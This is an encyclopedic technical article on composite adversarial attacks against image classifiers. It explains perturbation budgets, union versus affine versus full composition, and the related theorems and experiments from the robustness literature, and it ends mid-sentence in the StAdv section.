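# Composite adversarial attacks: combining several perturbation types in one input

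## Perturbation types and the ways to combine them

A composite adversarial attack fools a machine-learning model by making several different kinds of small change to the same input. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. An attacker might slightly shift a photograph's colours, rotate it a few degrees and then add faint noise to its pixels. A person still sees the same object, but the classifier may return a different label. Most of the founding work dates from 2019 to 2023. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) lists combined perturbations among the directions that still need exploring.

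An adversarial example is an altered input that stays close to the original, in some agreed sense, but that the model gets wrong. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a change too small to see altered the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a picture. Another model, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

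An adversarial input must stay close to the original. If an attacker could swap in a different picture, the resulting error would not be evidence of a weakness in the model. Researchers therefore decide in advance which changes are allowed. A perturbation type is one family of allowed changes with a limit on their size, called the type's budget.

A four-pixel grey image illustrates the definitions. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the two pixels in the top row are 0.8 and the two in the bottom row are 0.4. A toy classifier subtracts the bottom row's average from the top row's and labels the image "banded" if the difference is above 0.15 and "plain" otherwise. Here the difference is 0.4, so it correctly labels the image "banded".

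### Pixel noise

The most common perturbation type adds a separate number to every pixel. A norm measures the size of these changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An Lp ball is the set of all perturbations whose Lp norm is at most a given radius.

For a four-pixel image and a radius of 0.1, the L-infinity ball lets all four pixels move by 0.1 at once. The L1 ball lets one pixel move by 0.1, or all four by 0.025. The L2 ball lies in between and lets one pixel move by 0.1, or all four by 0.05.

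At equal radii the L-infinity ball contains the L1 and L2 balls, but in practice the radii differ. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses radii of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, each consisting of 3,072 numbers. With these radii, none of the three balls contains another. For example, shifting every number by 0.03 stays within the L-infinity limit but gives an L1 norm of about 92, far over 12. Changing twelve numbers from 0 to 1 just meets the L1 limit, but each change of 1 is far over the L-infinity limit of 0.03.

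### Semantic and spatial perturbations

Some changes are large by any pixel measure and still look harmless. Multiplying every pixel of the toy image by 0.8 changes the rows to 0.64 and 0.32. The top pixels change by 0.16, which is outside an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, yet the picture looks the same, only dimmer. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) explain in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that a single function applied to all pixels preserves the relations between them, such as shading and the edges of shapes, so it can change pixels more than independent noise can before anyone notices.

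Semantic perturbations change visually meaningful properties of an image, usually hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. The budget for each type is the interval of values that its single parameter can take. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) let the contrast and saturation factors range from 0.7 to 1.3, brightness shift by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the image rotate by up to 10 degrees. Their interval for hue covers the entire colour wheel, so the budget hardly limits it.

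Spatial perturbations move the content of the image. They include rotation (which belongs to both groups), translation, and flow perturbations, in which each pixel takes its value from a slightly displaced point. If the top row of the toy image samples from half a pixel lower, it blends with the bottom row and drops from 0.8 to 0.6, which is twice the change that the noise budget of 0.1 permits.

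*TaFD* (2026) distinguishes Lp noise, which mostly alters fine, high-frequency texture, from semantic attacks, which make plausible, large-scale changes. It argues that training for robustness to one conflicts with training for robustness to the other.

### Finding the worst change, and training on it

Knowing which changes are allowed does not tell the attacker which one works. The usual search relies on the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and its gradient gives the direction in which to push each pixel to increase it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in that direction and returns to the allowed set after each one. For L-infinity noise, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

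$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes around the original image $x$, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ is the correct label and $\Pi$ is the return to the allowed set.

On the toy image, the gradient points towards a darker top and a lighter bottom. With steps of 0.04, the rows go from 0.80 and 0.40 to 0.76 and 0.44, then to 0.72 and 0.48. A third step would give 0.68 and 0.52, which is outside the ball, so the projection moves the rows back to 0.70 and 0.50. The difference is now 0.20 and the classifier still labels the image "banded", so noise alone fails on this image.

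The toy classifier is simple enough that we can be sure no better noise exists, but we can't be sure of this for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attacker.

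The same loop also works on a single parameter, such as a contrast factor or an angle. Hsiung and colleagues run it on each component of a composite attack in turn and call this component-wise PGD.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In each round, PGD approximates the inner maximum by generating new adversarial examples against the current model. The training step then works toward the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to classify those examples correctly. The paper's best CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks tested. The formula covers only perturbations in the set $S$ chosen at the start, so it implies no protection against others.

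### Two measures of success

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies under attack. Hsiung and colleagues report both for a network trained against L-infinity noise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified 62.4% of unaltered images correctly, and 2.8% under an attack that combined all five semantic perturbations with noise. For every 1,000 images, the attack reduced the number classified correctly from 624 to 28, so it succeeded on 596 of the 624, or 95.5%.

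Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently, because only attack success rate accounts for a model's initial accuracy. When Hsiung and colleagues combined brightness, contrast and noise perturbations on CIFAR-10, a noise-trained model had a robust accuracy of 19.1%, compared with 16.5% for a model trained on a perceptual distance. But the attack success rate was also higher against the noise-trained model, at 78.0% compared with 77.0%, because its initial accuracy was 87.0% and the other model's was 71.6%. The gap in success rate is narrow, but it is a reason to check which measure a comparison uses.

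### Union, affine attack and full composition

Suppose an attacker has two perturbation types, $T_1$ and $T_2$, each a set of transformations within its full budget. Let $T_i(x)$ be the set of all images that type $i$ can make from $x$. It helps to distinguish three threats.

In the union of perturbation types, the attacker picks one type for each image and spends its whole budget:

$$U(x) = T_1(x) \cup T_2(x).$$

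Against a union of perturbation types, a model is robust on an image only if it withstands every type, so its accuracy can be lower than against the single type that lowers it most. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a model trained on L2 noise kept 83.95% accuracy under L2 noise, 49.22% under recolouring, 10.65% under a flow perturbation and 7.67% under L-infinity noise. Its accuracy against the union of all four was 3.16%.

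An affine attack applies both types to one image and divides a single budget between them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, introduced it. One type gets a share $\beta$ of its budget and the other gets $1-\beta$:

$$A(x) = \bigcup_{0 \le \beta \le 1} \{\, t_2(t_1(x)) : t_1 \in \beta T_1,\; t_2 \in (1-\beta)T_2 \,\}.$$

The CIFAR-10 budgets were 30 degrees of rotation with 3 pixels of translation, and L-infinity noise of 4/255. If the spatial type gets a quarter of its budget and the noise gets the remaining three quarters, the limits are 7.5 degrees, 0.75 pixels and noise of 3/255.

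Full composition drops the sharing. Every type acts on the same image with its full budget:

$$F(x) = \{\, t_2(t_1(x)) : t_1 \in T_1,\; t_2 \in T_2 \,\}.$$

Each additional perturbation type adds a step to the chain. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, build attacks this way, and so do Hsiung and colleagues. The defence *StyleAT* (2026) also applies one type on top of another, training face-recognition models by running PGD on faces that a semantic attack has already edited.

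Each set contains the one before it, provided that every type includes "no change" and that the order of application is the same throughout. For the first inclusion, set $\beta = 1$. The second type then has no budget and can only leave the image alone, so $A(x)$ contains all of $T_1(x)$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives all of $T_2(x)$ in the same way. For the second inclusion, shrinking a ball or an interval towards "no change" never leads outside it, so $\beta T_1$ lies within $T_1$ and $(1-\beta)T_2$ within $T_2$. Hence

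$$U(x) \subseteq A(x) \subseteq F(x).$$

The toy image shows that the inclusions can be strict. Let $T_1$ be a contrast factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and $T_2$ L-infinity noise of radius 0.1. An even split allows a factor of 0.9 and noise of 0.05, which can produce row values of 0.67 and 0.41. Noise alone cannot produce these values because the top row has moved by 0.13, and contrast alone cannot because one row got darker and the other lighter. Full composition can reach 0.54 and 0.42, which moves the top row further than any split of a single budget can. Laidlaw and Feizi prove more generally for this pair of types that if the contrast range is wider than the noise radius and some pixel is bright enough, the full composition contains images that neither type can produce by itself.

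| Attack on the toy image | Smallest difference between rows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | banded |
| Contrast alone | 0.32 | banded |
| Noise alone (also the best the union can do) | 0.20 | banded |
| Affine, even split | 0.26 | banded |
| Affine, best split (everything on noise) | 0.20 | banded |
| Full composition, contrast then noise | 0.12 | plain |
| Full composition, noise then contrast | 0.16 | banded |

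The last two rows differ only in the order of the perturbations. Applying the contrast change second also shrinks the effect of the noise, which is enough for the classifier to label the input correctly.

### Larger sets and fair comparisons

Because of the inclusions, part of the ranking is settled before any experiment. Jordan and colleagues note that loosening the limits cannot weaken an attack, since every change allowed before is still allowed. Against a perfect attacker, robust accuracy can only stay level or fall from the union to the affine attack to full composition. (A real search may miss good attacks in the larger set, so measured numbers need not obey this.)

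A fall in accuracy under full composition may therefore partly reflect a larger allowed change. In the toy case, the larger change explains the entire fall. When the two types share one budget, mixing them is no more effective than noise alone, and the classifier fails only when their separate budgets are added together.

Jordan and colleagues measured the accuracy of a real network trained on CIFAR-10 against noise and flow combined. Accuracy was 36.09% under noise of up to 8/255, 24.30% under flow of up to 1.6 pixels, and 9.74% under both at full strength. With both budgets halved, the combined attack left accuracy at 28.20%, so it was weaker than flow alone. Much of the drop to 9.74% therefore seems to come from the doubled total budget. However, this comparison covers only one fixed split, and an affine attacker could choose the best split for each image. Tramèr and Boneh tested that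 freer attacker and found that combining noise with rotation on a single shared budget beats the union, so mixing itself makes the attack somewhat stronger.

A larger set of allowed changes does not necessarily produce a more visible change. Jordan and colleagues found that the full-strength combination produced images closer to the originals than flow alone did, scoring 4.13 against 5.00 on a learned measure of visual difference. A "single budget" is a convention, because nothing fixes how many degrees of rotation equal a given amount of noise. Combined changes can still severely alter what a picture means, so *NAPPure* (2025) reduces the size of each of the four types it applies in one attack.

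### Two attacks with the same name

Two different methods are called "Composite Adversarial Attack" (CAA). In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) chain attack algorithms, using a genetic search to choose the chain from a pool of 32 operations. Hsiung and colleagues chain perturbation types and learn their order. We call the first method "searched CAA" and the second "scheduled CAA".

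Searched and scheduled CAA set their perturbation budgets differently. In its L-infinity and L2 versions, searched CAA checks the accumulated change between one algorithm and the next and cuts it back to a single overall radius, so the allowed set stays the same size and any gain comes from better searching. Mao and colleagues also built an unrestricted version, mostly from image corruptions, that has no such limit. Scheduled CAA gives every component its own full interval, so it is a form of full composition.

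## Splitting one budget between two perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh introduced the affine attack to test whether a model that withstands each of two perturbation types also withstands a mixture of them. The attacker splits one budget into shares $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and setting $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives a pure attack. Whether a mixture is stronger than the union of the two pure attacks depends on the perturbation types and the classifier. If the classifier is linear, mixing two kinds of pixel noise gives the attacker no advantage, but mixing noise with rotation does.

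To give rotation and translation a share of the budget, Tramèr and Boneh scale the angle and the shift in their experiments, but in their proofs they scale the number of positions to which the attacker can move one important pixel. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels reach 7 × 7 = 49 positions. With a third of the budget, the attacker can reach about 16 positions under the measure used in the proofs, but only 9 under the one used in the experiments, which limits the shift to 1 pixel.

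### Two kinds of noise against a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks one of two labels by the sign of the total:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x + b).$$

In a linear classifier with weights $w$, noise $r$ changes the score by $w \cdot r$ for every image. Claim 3 in Tramèr and Boneh's paper is that, for such a classifier, an affine mix of two Lp attacks produces exactly the same error rate as their union.

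To prove it, take an image with the label +1, so that the attacker wants to lower the total. Let $m$ be the largest reduction that any single perturbation from either full ball can achieve. Every affine perturbation has the form $\beta r_1 + (1-\beta) r_2$, where $r_1$ comes from the first full ball and $r_2$ from the second. Its effect is

$$w\cdot\big(\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_2\big)=\beta\,(w\cdot r_1)+(1-\beta)\,(w\cdot r_2)\;\ge\;-\beta m-(1-\beta)m=-m.$$

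No mixture lowers the total by more than $m$, and one of the pure attacks lowers it by exactly $m$. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the label −1. The two attackers can therefore flip exactly the same images, for any distribution of data.

The toy classifier from the previous section is linear, with weights of 1/2 on the top pixels and −1/2 on the bottom ones. L-infinity noise of radius 0.1 cuts the difference between the rows by 0.20. L1 noise of radius 0.3 can darken one top pixel from 0.8 to 0.5, which cuts the difference by 0.15. An even split cuts it by 0.10 + 0.075 = 0.175. The reduction changes linearly with $\beta$ between 0.15 and 0.20, so the strongest attack always puts the whole budget into one perturbation type, here L-infinity.

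### The mixture as a convex hull

The affine perturbations from two Lp balls (with $p \ge 1$, so that the balls are convex) fill exactly the convex hull of the balls' union, which is the smallest convex set containing both balls. Any point in the hull is a weighted average of points from the two balls. Because each ball is convex, the weighted average of the points from that ball stays inside it. The original point is therefore a weighted average of one point from each ball, which is an affine perturbation.

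With two pixels, the L-infinity ball is a square and the L1 ball is a diamond. If each shape's corners stick out past the other's sides, their union is an eight-pointed star, and the convex hull fills in the notches to make an octagon. A linear function on an octagon reaches its highest value at a corner, and every corner belongs to the square or the diamond. The points that mixing adds in the notches therefore harm a linear classifier no more than the best unmixed attack does.

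Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, reach the same conclusion using half-spaces. A linear classifier divides image space into two half-spaces. If both balls lie entirely in the correct one, so does every point between them.

Neural networks aren't linear, but they can be nearly linear close to a given image. Tramèr and Boneh extend Claim 3 to models that are linear within the two balls around each data point. However, some mixed perturbations lie outside both balls, so the model has to be linear across the balls' whole convex hull. For a ReLU network, linearity within the balls guarantees this. The network divides the space of images into convex regions and is linear on each, so a region that contains both balls also contains their hull.

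### How much larger the hull is

Croce and Hein measured the extra room by asking how large an L2 ball fits inside each shape. Let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_\infty$ be the L1 and L-infinity radii, neither ball containing the other, and let $d$ be the number of values in an image. For the union, the answer is

$$r_{\text{union}}=\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}.$$

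A perturbation that leaves both balls needs one value beyond $\epsilon_\infty$ and a total change beyond $\epsilon_1$. The way to do this with the smallest L2 norm is to put one value at $\epsilon_\infty$ and spread the rest evenly over all the others. For the hull, they obtain

$$r_{\text{hull}}=\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$.

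Croce and Hein prove the second formula by working through the faces of the hull, but linear functions give a quicker check. For a linear function with weights $w$, the best L1 attack changes the output by $\epsilon_1$ times the largest absolute weight, and the best L-infinity attack changes it by $\epsilon_\infty$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The flat surface that bounds the hull in the direction $w$ lies at a distance from the hull's center equal to the larger of these two changes divided by the L2 norm of $w$. We want the direction that minimizes this distance.

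If $w$ is scaled so that neither attack achieves more than 1, each weight is at most $1/\epsilon_1$ and the weights sum to at most $1/\epsilon_\infty$. The L2 norm is then largest when as many weights as possible equal $1/\epsilon_1$. The limit on the sum allows a whole number $k = \epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha$ of these, plus one weight of $\alpha/\epsilon_1$. The squared norm is therefore $(k+\alpha^2)/\epsilon_1^2$, and the reciprocal of the norm is the formula above.

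Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments use an L1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.84, and an L-infinity radius of 4/255, or about 0.0157. Their ratio is exactly 500, so $\alpha$ is 0 and

$$r_{\text{hull}}=\frac{7.843}{\sqrt{500}}\approx 0.351,\qquad r_{\text{union}}=\sqrt{0.0157^2+\frac{7.827^2}{3071}}\approx 0.142.$$

The largest L2 ball inside the hull has about two and a half times the radius of the largest one inside the union. The hull is narrowest in the direction of a classifier that puts equal weight on 500 of the 3,072 values and ignores the rest, because the two pure attacks are equally effective against it. The radius for the union shrinks as images get larger, but the radius for the hull does not depend on the dimension. Croce and Hein found that in 3,072 dimensions the ratio is about 5.3 for the least favourable radii.

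A linear classifier that is robust to the union of the two balls is also robust to the larger ball that contains their mixtures. For a ReLU network, this holds only where both balls fit inside one linear region and on the correct side of the decision boundary. Croce and Hein trained networks to widen these regions. On CIFAR-10, at the small radii of 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity, they certified 35.4% of test images against the union of all three balls, while no other training method in their comparison exceeded 2%. They certified each ball separately, so the 35.4% does not cover mixtures.

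Later defences also rely on the convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses it to justify training only on L1 and L-infinity noise, on the grounds that the hull also covers the norms in between. The paper describes the resulting L2 robustness as guaranteed for an affine classifier and "at least plausible" for a ReLU network. It gives an L2 radius of 0.6178 for an L1 radius of 12 and an L-infinity radius of 8/255, but the formula gives 0.614. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) starts from the same theorem, but notes that fine-tuning a model against L1 noise may reduce its L-infinity robustness.

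### A task on which the split defeats every classifier

If the classifier is nonlinear, splitting the budget between two perturbation types can make an attack stronger than using it all on either one. Tramèr and Boneh prove this (their Theorem 11) with an artificial task that has two equally likely labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak features, with $d$ at least 200. The strong feature equals $y$ in 97.7% of cases and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean $y\eta$, where $\eta = 2/\sqrt{d}$.

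With 200 weak features, $\eta$ is only 0.14, so one of them alone is almost worthless as evidence. Together they are as reliable as the strong feature. Define

$$X = y\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i,$$

which measures how strongly they support the true label. It has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so it is positive 97.7% of the time.

The attacker has L-infinity noise of radius $1.5\eta$ and L1 noise of radius 3. The L-infinity attack can push the mean of every weak feature past zero, so that on average each one points to the wrong label, but it moves the strong feature by at most 0.21, which leaves it largely intact. The L1 attack can reverse the strong feature using slightly more than 1 of its budget of 3. It can do little to the weak features, because shifting all 200 of them to a mean of zero would take an L1 budget of about 28.

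An affine attacker that puts weight $\beta = 2/3$ on the L-infinity noise has a noise radius of $\eta$, which is just enough to shift the mean of every weak feature to zero. Its L1 budget is 1, which is just enough to set the strong feature to zero.

| Attack | Strong feature | Mean of each weak feature, in the direction of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| None | right in 97.7% of cases | $+\eta$ |
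| L-infinity, full budget | same sign as before | $-0.5\eta$ |
| L1, full budget | reversed | close to $+\eta$ |
| Affine, $\beta = 2/3$ | always 0 | 0 |

After the affine attack, inputs labeled +1 and inputs labeled −1 have identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than the 50% accuracy of guessing.

Against the union, however, a good classifier exists. Tramèr and Boneh propose

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\Big).$$

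Taking only the sign of the strong feature $x_0$ limits the damage from L1 noise, because the first term can only fall from 3 to −3 however far the attacker pushes $x_0$.

Suppose the strong feature is right before the attack. The L-infinity attack lowers $X$ by 6, so the classifier is still correct if $3 + X - 6 > 0$, or $X > 3$. The L1 attack flips the first term and uses the rest of its budget on the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh count the flip as using 2 units of the budget, and the remaining 1 lowers $X$ by $2/\sqrt d$. The classifier therefore withstands both attacks whenever $X > 3 + 2/\sqrt d$. For $d = 200$ this threshold is 3.14, which $X$ exceeds with probability 66.6%. Multiplying by 97.7%, the probability that the strong feature is right, gives an accuracy of at least 65%.

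The proof has a small error. The attacker can flip the sign of $x_0$ by pushing it just past zero, which uses little more than 1 unit of the budget rather than 2. Nearly 2 units remain for the weak features, so the threshold rises to 3.28 and the printed classifier's accuracy falls to about 62.5% at $d = 200$. Lowering the weight on the strong feature from 3 to $3 - 2/\sqrt d$ fixes the error. Both pure attacks then have the same threshold of $3 + 2/\sqrt d$, the 65% guarantee holds again, and the theorem remains true.

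Claim 3 implies that no linear classifier could have achieved this result, because a linear classifier with 65% accuracy against the union would also have 65% against the affine attack.

With L-infinity noise of $2\eta$ and L1 noise of 2, the union alone is already too strong, because each pure attack can fully reverse its own source of evidence. A +1 input under L-infinity noise then looks just like a −1 input under L1 noise. A classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. Theorem 11 requires smaller budgets that are still large enough for the two shares together to erase all the evidence. Tramèr and Boneh note that such distributions are much simpler than real data. The theorem shows that robustness to a union of noises need not carry over to mixtures, but it doesn't show how often this failure occurs for photographs.

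### Rotation and translation escape the linear argument

Mixing noise with rotation and translation helps the attacker even against a linear classifier. Tramèr and Boneh use the same task, except that the features now form a grid of pixels and the strong feature varies around $y$ instead of being exactly 1 or −1. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them doesn't help the attacker on average. A spatial attacker can gain only by swapping the strong feature with a weak one, and its budget $N$ is the number of positions where the strong feature can end up, including its original position.

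These two types are hard to resist together even when an attacker doesn't mix them in one input. With 49 positions, at least 200 weak features and L-infinity noise of $2\eta$, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against the noise, and another can do the same against the swaps. But any one classifier has an average error of at least roughly 42.5% across the two.

Theorem 4 concerns linear classifiers that give the strong feature the largest weight and all other features smaller positive weights. For any such classifier and any $N$ above 2, the affine attack has a strictly higher error rate than the union. The proof constructs an input that the classifier gets right under either pure attack but wrong under a mixture of the two.

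One unit of damage is the amount by which the full L-infinity noise can lower the classifier's total. The input has a margin of 1.1 units, so noise alone leaves 0.1. Next to the strong feature $x_0$ is $x_1$, which has both the smallest value and the smallest weight of the features within reach. The gap between $x_0$ and $x_1$ is such that swapping them lowers the total by exactly one unit, and no other swap lowers it more. The spatial attack alone therefore also leaves 0.1, and the classifier withstands the union.

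With $N = 10$, a fifth of the spatial budget covers two positions, the original and the one next to it. That is enough for the damaging swap and leaves four fifths of the noise budget.

| Attack | Damage from the swap | Damage from noise | What remains of the 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Spatial attack alone | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Affine, one fifth spatial | 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

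The proof of Claim 3 fails for spatial perturbations because their damage does not grow in proportion to the budget. A fifth of the noise radius does a fifth of the harm, whereas a fifth of the spatial budget can do as much harm as all of it. The hull between an image and its rotated copy consists of blends of the two, like double exposures, and an image rotated half as far is not such a blend. The affine set therefore contains images outside the hull, where the argument about corners does not apply.

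The theorem does not show how many inputs behave this way. Because the features vary continuously, the same mixture also succeeds against inputs close to the constructed one, and these have positive probability, though it may be tiny. The construction also requires the damaging move to be small. If the worst position were reachable only with the whole spatial budget, the attacker would have nothing left for noise.

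Evidence from real networks suggests that small rotations are often enough. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, plotted which angles between −30 and 30 degrees fool ImageNet classifiers. These angles form scattered groups, so a network that fails at 25 degrees may also fail at 6, and an attacker who finds the smaller angle saves most of the budget.

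### Computing the mixed attacks

The same irregularity makes gradients unreliable for finding the worst rotation. Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 92.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Running 200 steps of PGD on the angle and shift lowered accuracy to 62.7%. Trying ten random combinations and keeping the worst lowered it to 20.1%, and trying all 775 combinations on a grid lowered it to 2.8%.

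For the mixture of L-infinity noise with rotation and translation, Tramèr and Boneh therefore choose the spatial part by random sampling. The attack picks a random rotation of up to $30\beta$ degrees and a random shift of up to $3\beta$ pixels, then holds them fixed while it runs PGD for noise of radius $(1-\beta)\epsilon$. It repeats this with other random choices and keeps the most harmful result.

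Tramèr and Boneh's published code adds the noise to the unrotated image, then rotates the result inside the model. Rotation resamples the image, making each new pixel a weighted average of a few old ones, so the noise is slightly smoothed and never exceeds its original limit. Adding the noise after the rotation would give the attacker every option that this order gives and some more, so the implemented attack is, if anything, weaker than it could be.

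To mix L-infinity and L1 noise, the attack keeps a separate perturbation for each and adds both to the image. It computes the gradient on the combined image, takes a step with the L-infinity perturbation, and projects it back into its reduced ball. It then computes a new gradient, does the same for the L1 perturbation, and keeps alternating between the two.

The L1 steps need a special method because the textbook step for that norm changes only the one value with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh's alternative, Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE), changes a group of values with large gradients at once. Their CIFAR-10 evaluation script sets this group to the top 1%, or about 31 of the 3,072 values in an image.

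Unless the user fixes $\beta$, the code draws it at random for each image and each restart. It practically never draws exactly 0 or 1, so this version of the affine attack excludes the pure attacks, which the definition includes. It could therefore fail on an image that the model misclassifies only under a full-strength pure attack. The evaluation scripts published with the code do not run the affine attack, so they do not show how many random choices of $\beta$ or rotations were used to obtain the published accuracies.

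### Accuracy of models trained on the union

Tramèr and Boneh ran these attacks on models trained with their "max" strategy, which uses whichever of the two pure attacks is worse for each image. Their alternative, "avg", trains on both. The L-infinity radius was 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The last column below gives the net loss as a share of the images that withstood the union.

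| Data and types | Accuracy under union | Accuracy under affine attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity with rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity with rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity with L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 5% |

On MNIST, letting the attacker mix perturbation types reduced accuracy far more than letting the attacker choose between them. The model had 89.6% accuracy under noise and 85.6% under rotation and translation. Accuracy fell only to 83.8% when the attacker could choose either type, but fell another 21 points when the attacker could combine them. Robustness to the union was therefore a poor guide to robustness against mixtures, even though the model had trained on both types.

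The two types share one budget, so this drop in accuracy can't come from letting each use its full allowance. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier added L-infinity noise to rotations and translations and found that the accuracy losses roughly added up, but their attacker didn't have to split a budget, so Tramèr and Boneh's experiment is the stricter comparison. Tramèr and Boneh tried every rotation and shift on the grid for the union but used random ones for the mixture. A more thorough search of the mixture would probably widen the gap.

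Tramèr and Boneh left out the mixture of noises on MNIST because their models there had learned to mask their gradients. The first layer of such a model ignores small changes to the black background, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which pixels to change. A gradient-based affine attack would therefore have looked weaker than it is.

### Whether three points count as "no stronger"

For the two spatial mixtures, accuracy falls by far too much for the choice of 1,000 test images to explain it. The result for L-infinity with L1 is harder to interpret. Tramèr and Boneh take the fall from 61.1% to 58.0% as agreeing with Claim 3 and conclude that mixtures of Lp noise are no stronger than their union.

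The difference is 31 images out of 1,000. Both attacks ran on the same model and presumably on the same images, so most of the sampling variation cancels out, and the remaining uncertainty depends on how many images the model classified correctly under one attack but not the other. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and a gap of 3.1 points would be well within the range of chance.

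If the mixture had flipped every image that the union flipped, plus 31 more, chance could not explain the gap. But the code rarely tries a pure attack, so the mixture probably missed some of the union's 389 images and flipped more than 31 others. The gap would stop being significant at the 5% level only if the mixture had missed about 110 or more of the 389. Tramèr and Boneh do not report how many it missed. Missing over a quarter seems high for an attack that uses the same kinds of noise, though it is possible at half strength.

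A second possibility is that the extra 31 images come from more searching rather than from mixing. Each additional attack has some chance of finding an error that the earlier ones missed, so a more persistent pure attack might have found the same images. Tramèr and Boneh's breakdown gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. SLIDE alone left the model with 63.1% accuracy under L1 noise, and adding two quite different L1 attacks lowered that only to 62.5%. If more searching lowers accuracy by about half a point, it doesn't easily explain a drop of three points.

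The measurements therefore fit "slightly stronger" better than "no stronger". That would not contradict Claim 3, which applies exactly only to linear models. A network that is nearly linear around most images could still be nonlinear enough around a few for a mixture to fool it. The contrast with rotation and translation remains, since the same CIFAR-10 noise budget gained three times as much there. Running both attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the pure attacks included among the choices of $\beta$, would reduce even the unpaired standard error to about 0.7 points and largely settle the question for that model.

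## Combining pixel noise with deformation and recolouring

A rotation with translation has only three parameters, while StAdv (2018) and ReColorAdv (2019) give the attacker far more freedom. StAdv bends the image by moving each pixel slightly, and ReColorAdv changes the colours by applying one function to every pixel. Jordan and colleagues combined StAdv with L-infinity noise, and Laidlaw and Feizi combined both with ReColorAdv. Their results help show whether combined attacks are stronger at a given perturbation size or just use larger perturbations.

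### Moving pixels with a flow field

StAdv comes from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. It is a flow perturbation in which every pixel has its own displacement $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$. The sampled point usually lies between pixels, so the attack averages the four surrounding ones:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{(i)}=\sum_{q} x^{(q)}\,\big(1-|u^{(i)}-u^{(q)}|\big)\big(1-|v^{(i)}-v^{(q)}|\big).$$

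Here $(u^{(i)}, v^{(i)})$ is the sampled point and $q$ runs over its four neighbours. If the point lies a quarter of a pixel to the right of the original pixel, its value is three quarters of the original pixel's value plus one quarter of the value of the pixel on the right. Gradients pass through this average, so the attacker can search for a harmful flow in the same way as for harmful noise.

The attack minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{flow}$. The first term falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. The second adds up how differently neighbouring pixels move:

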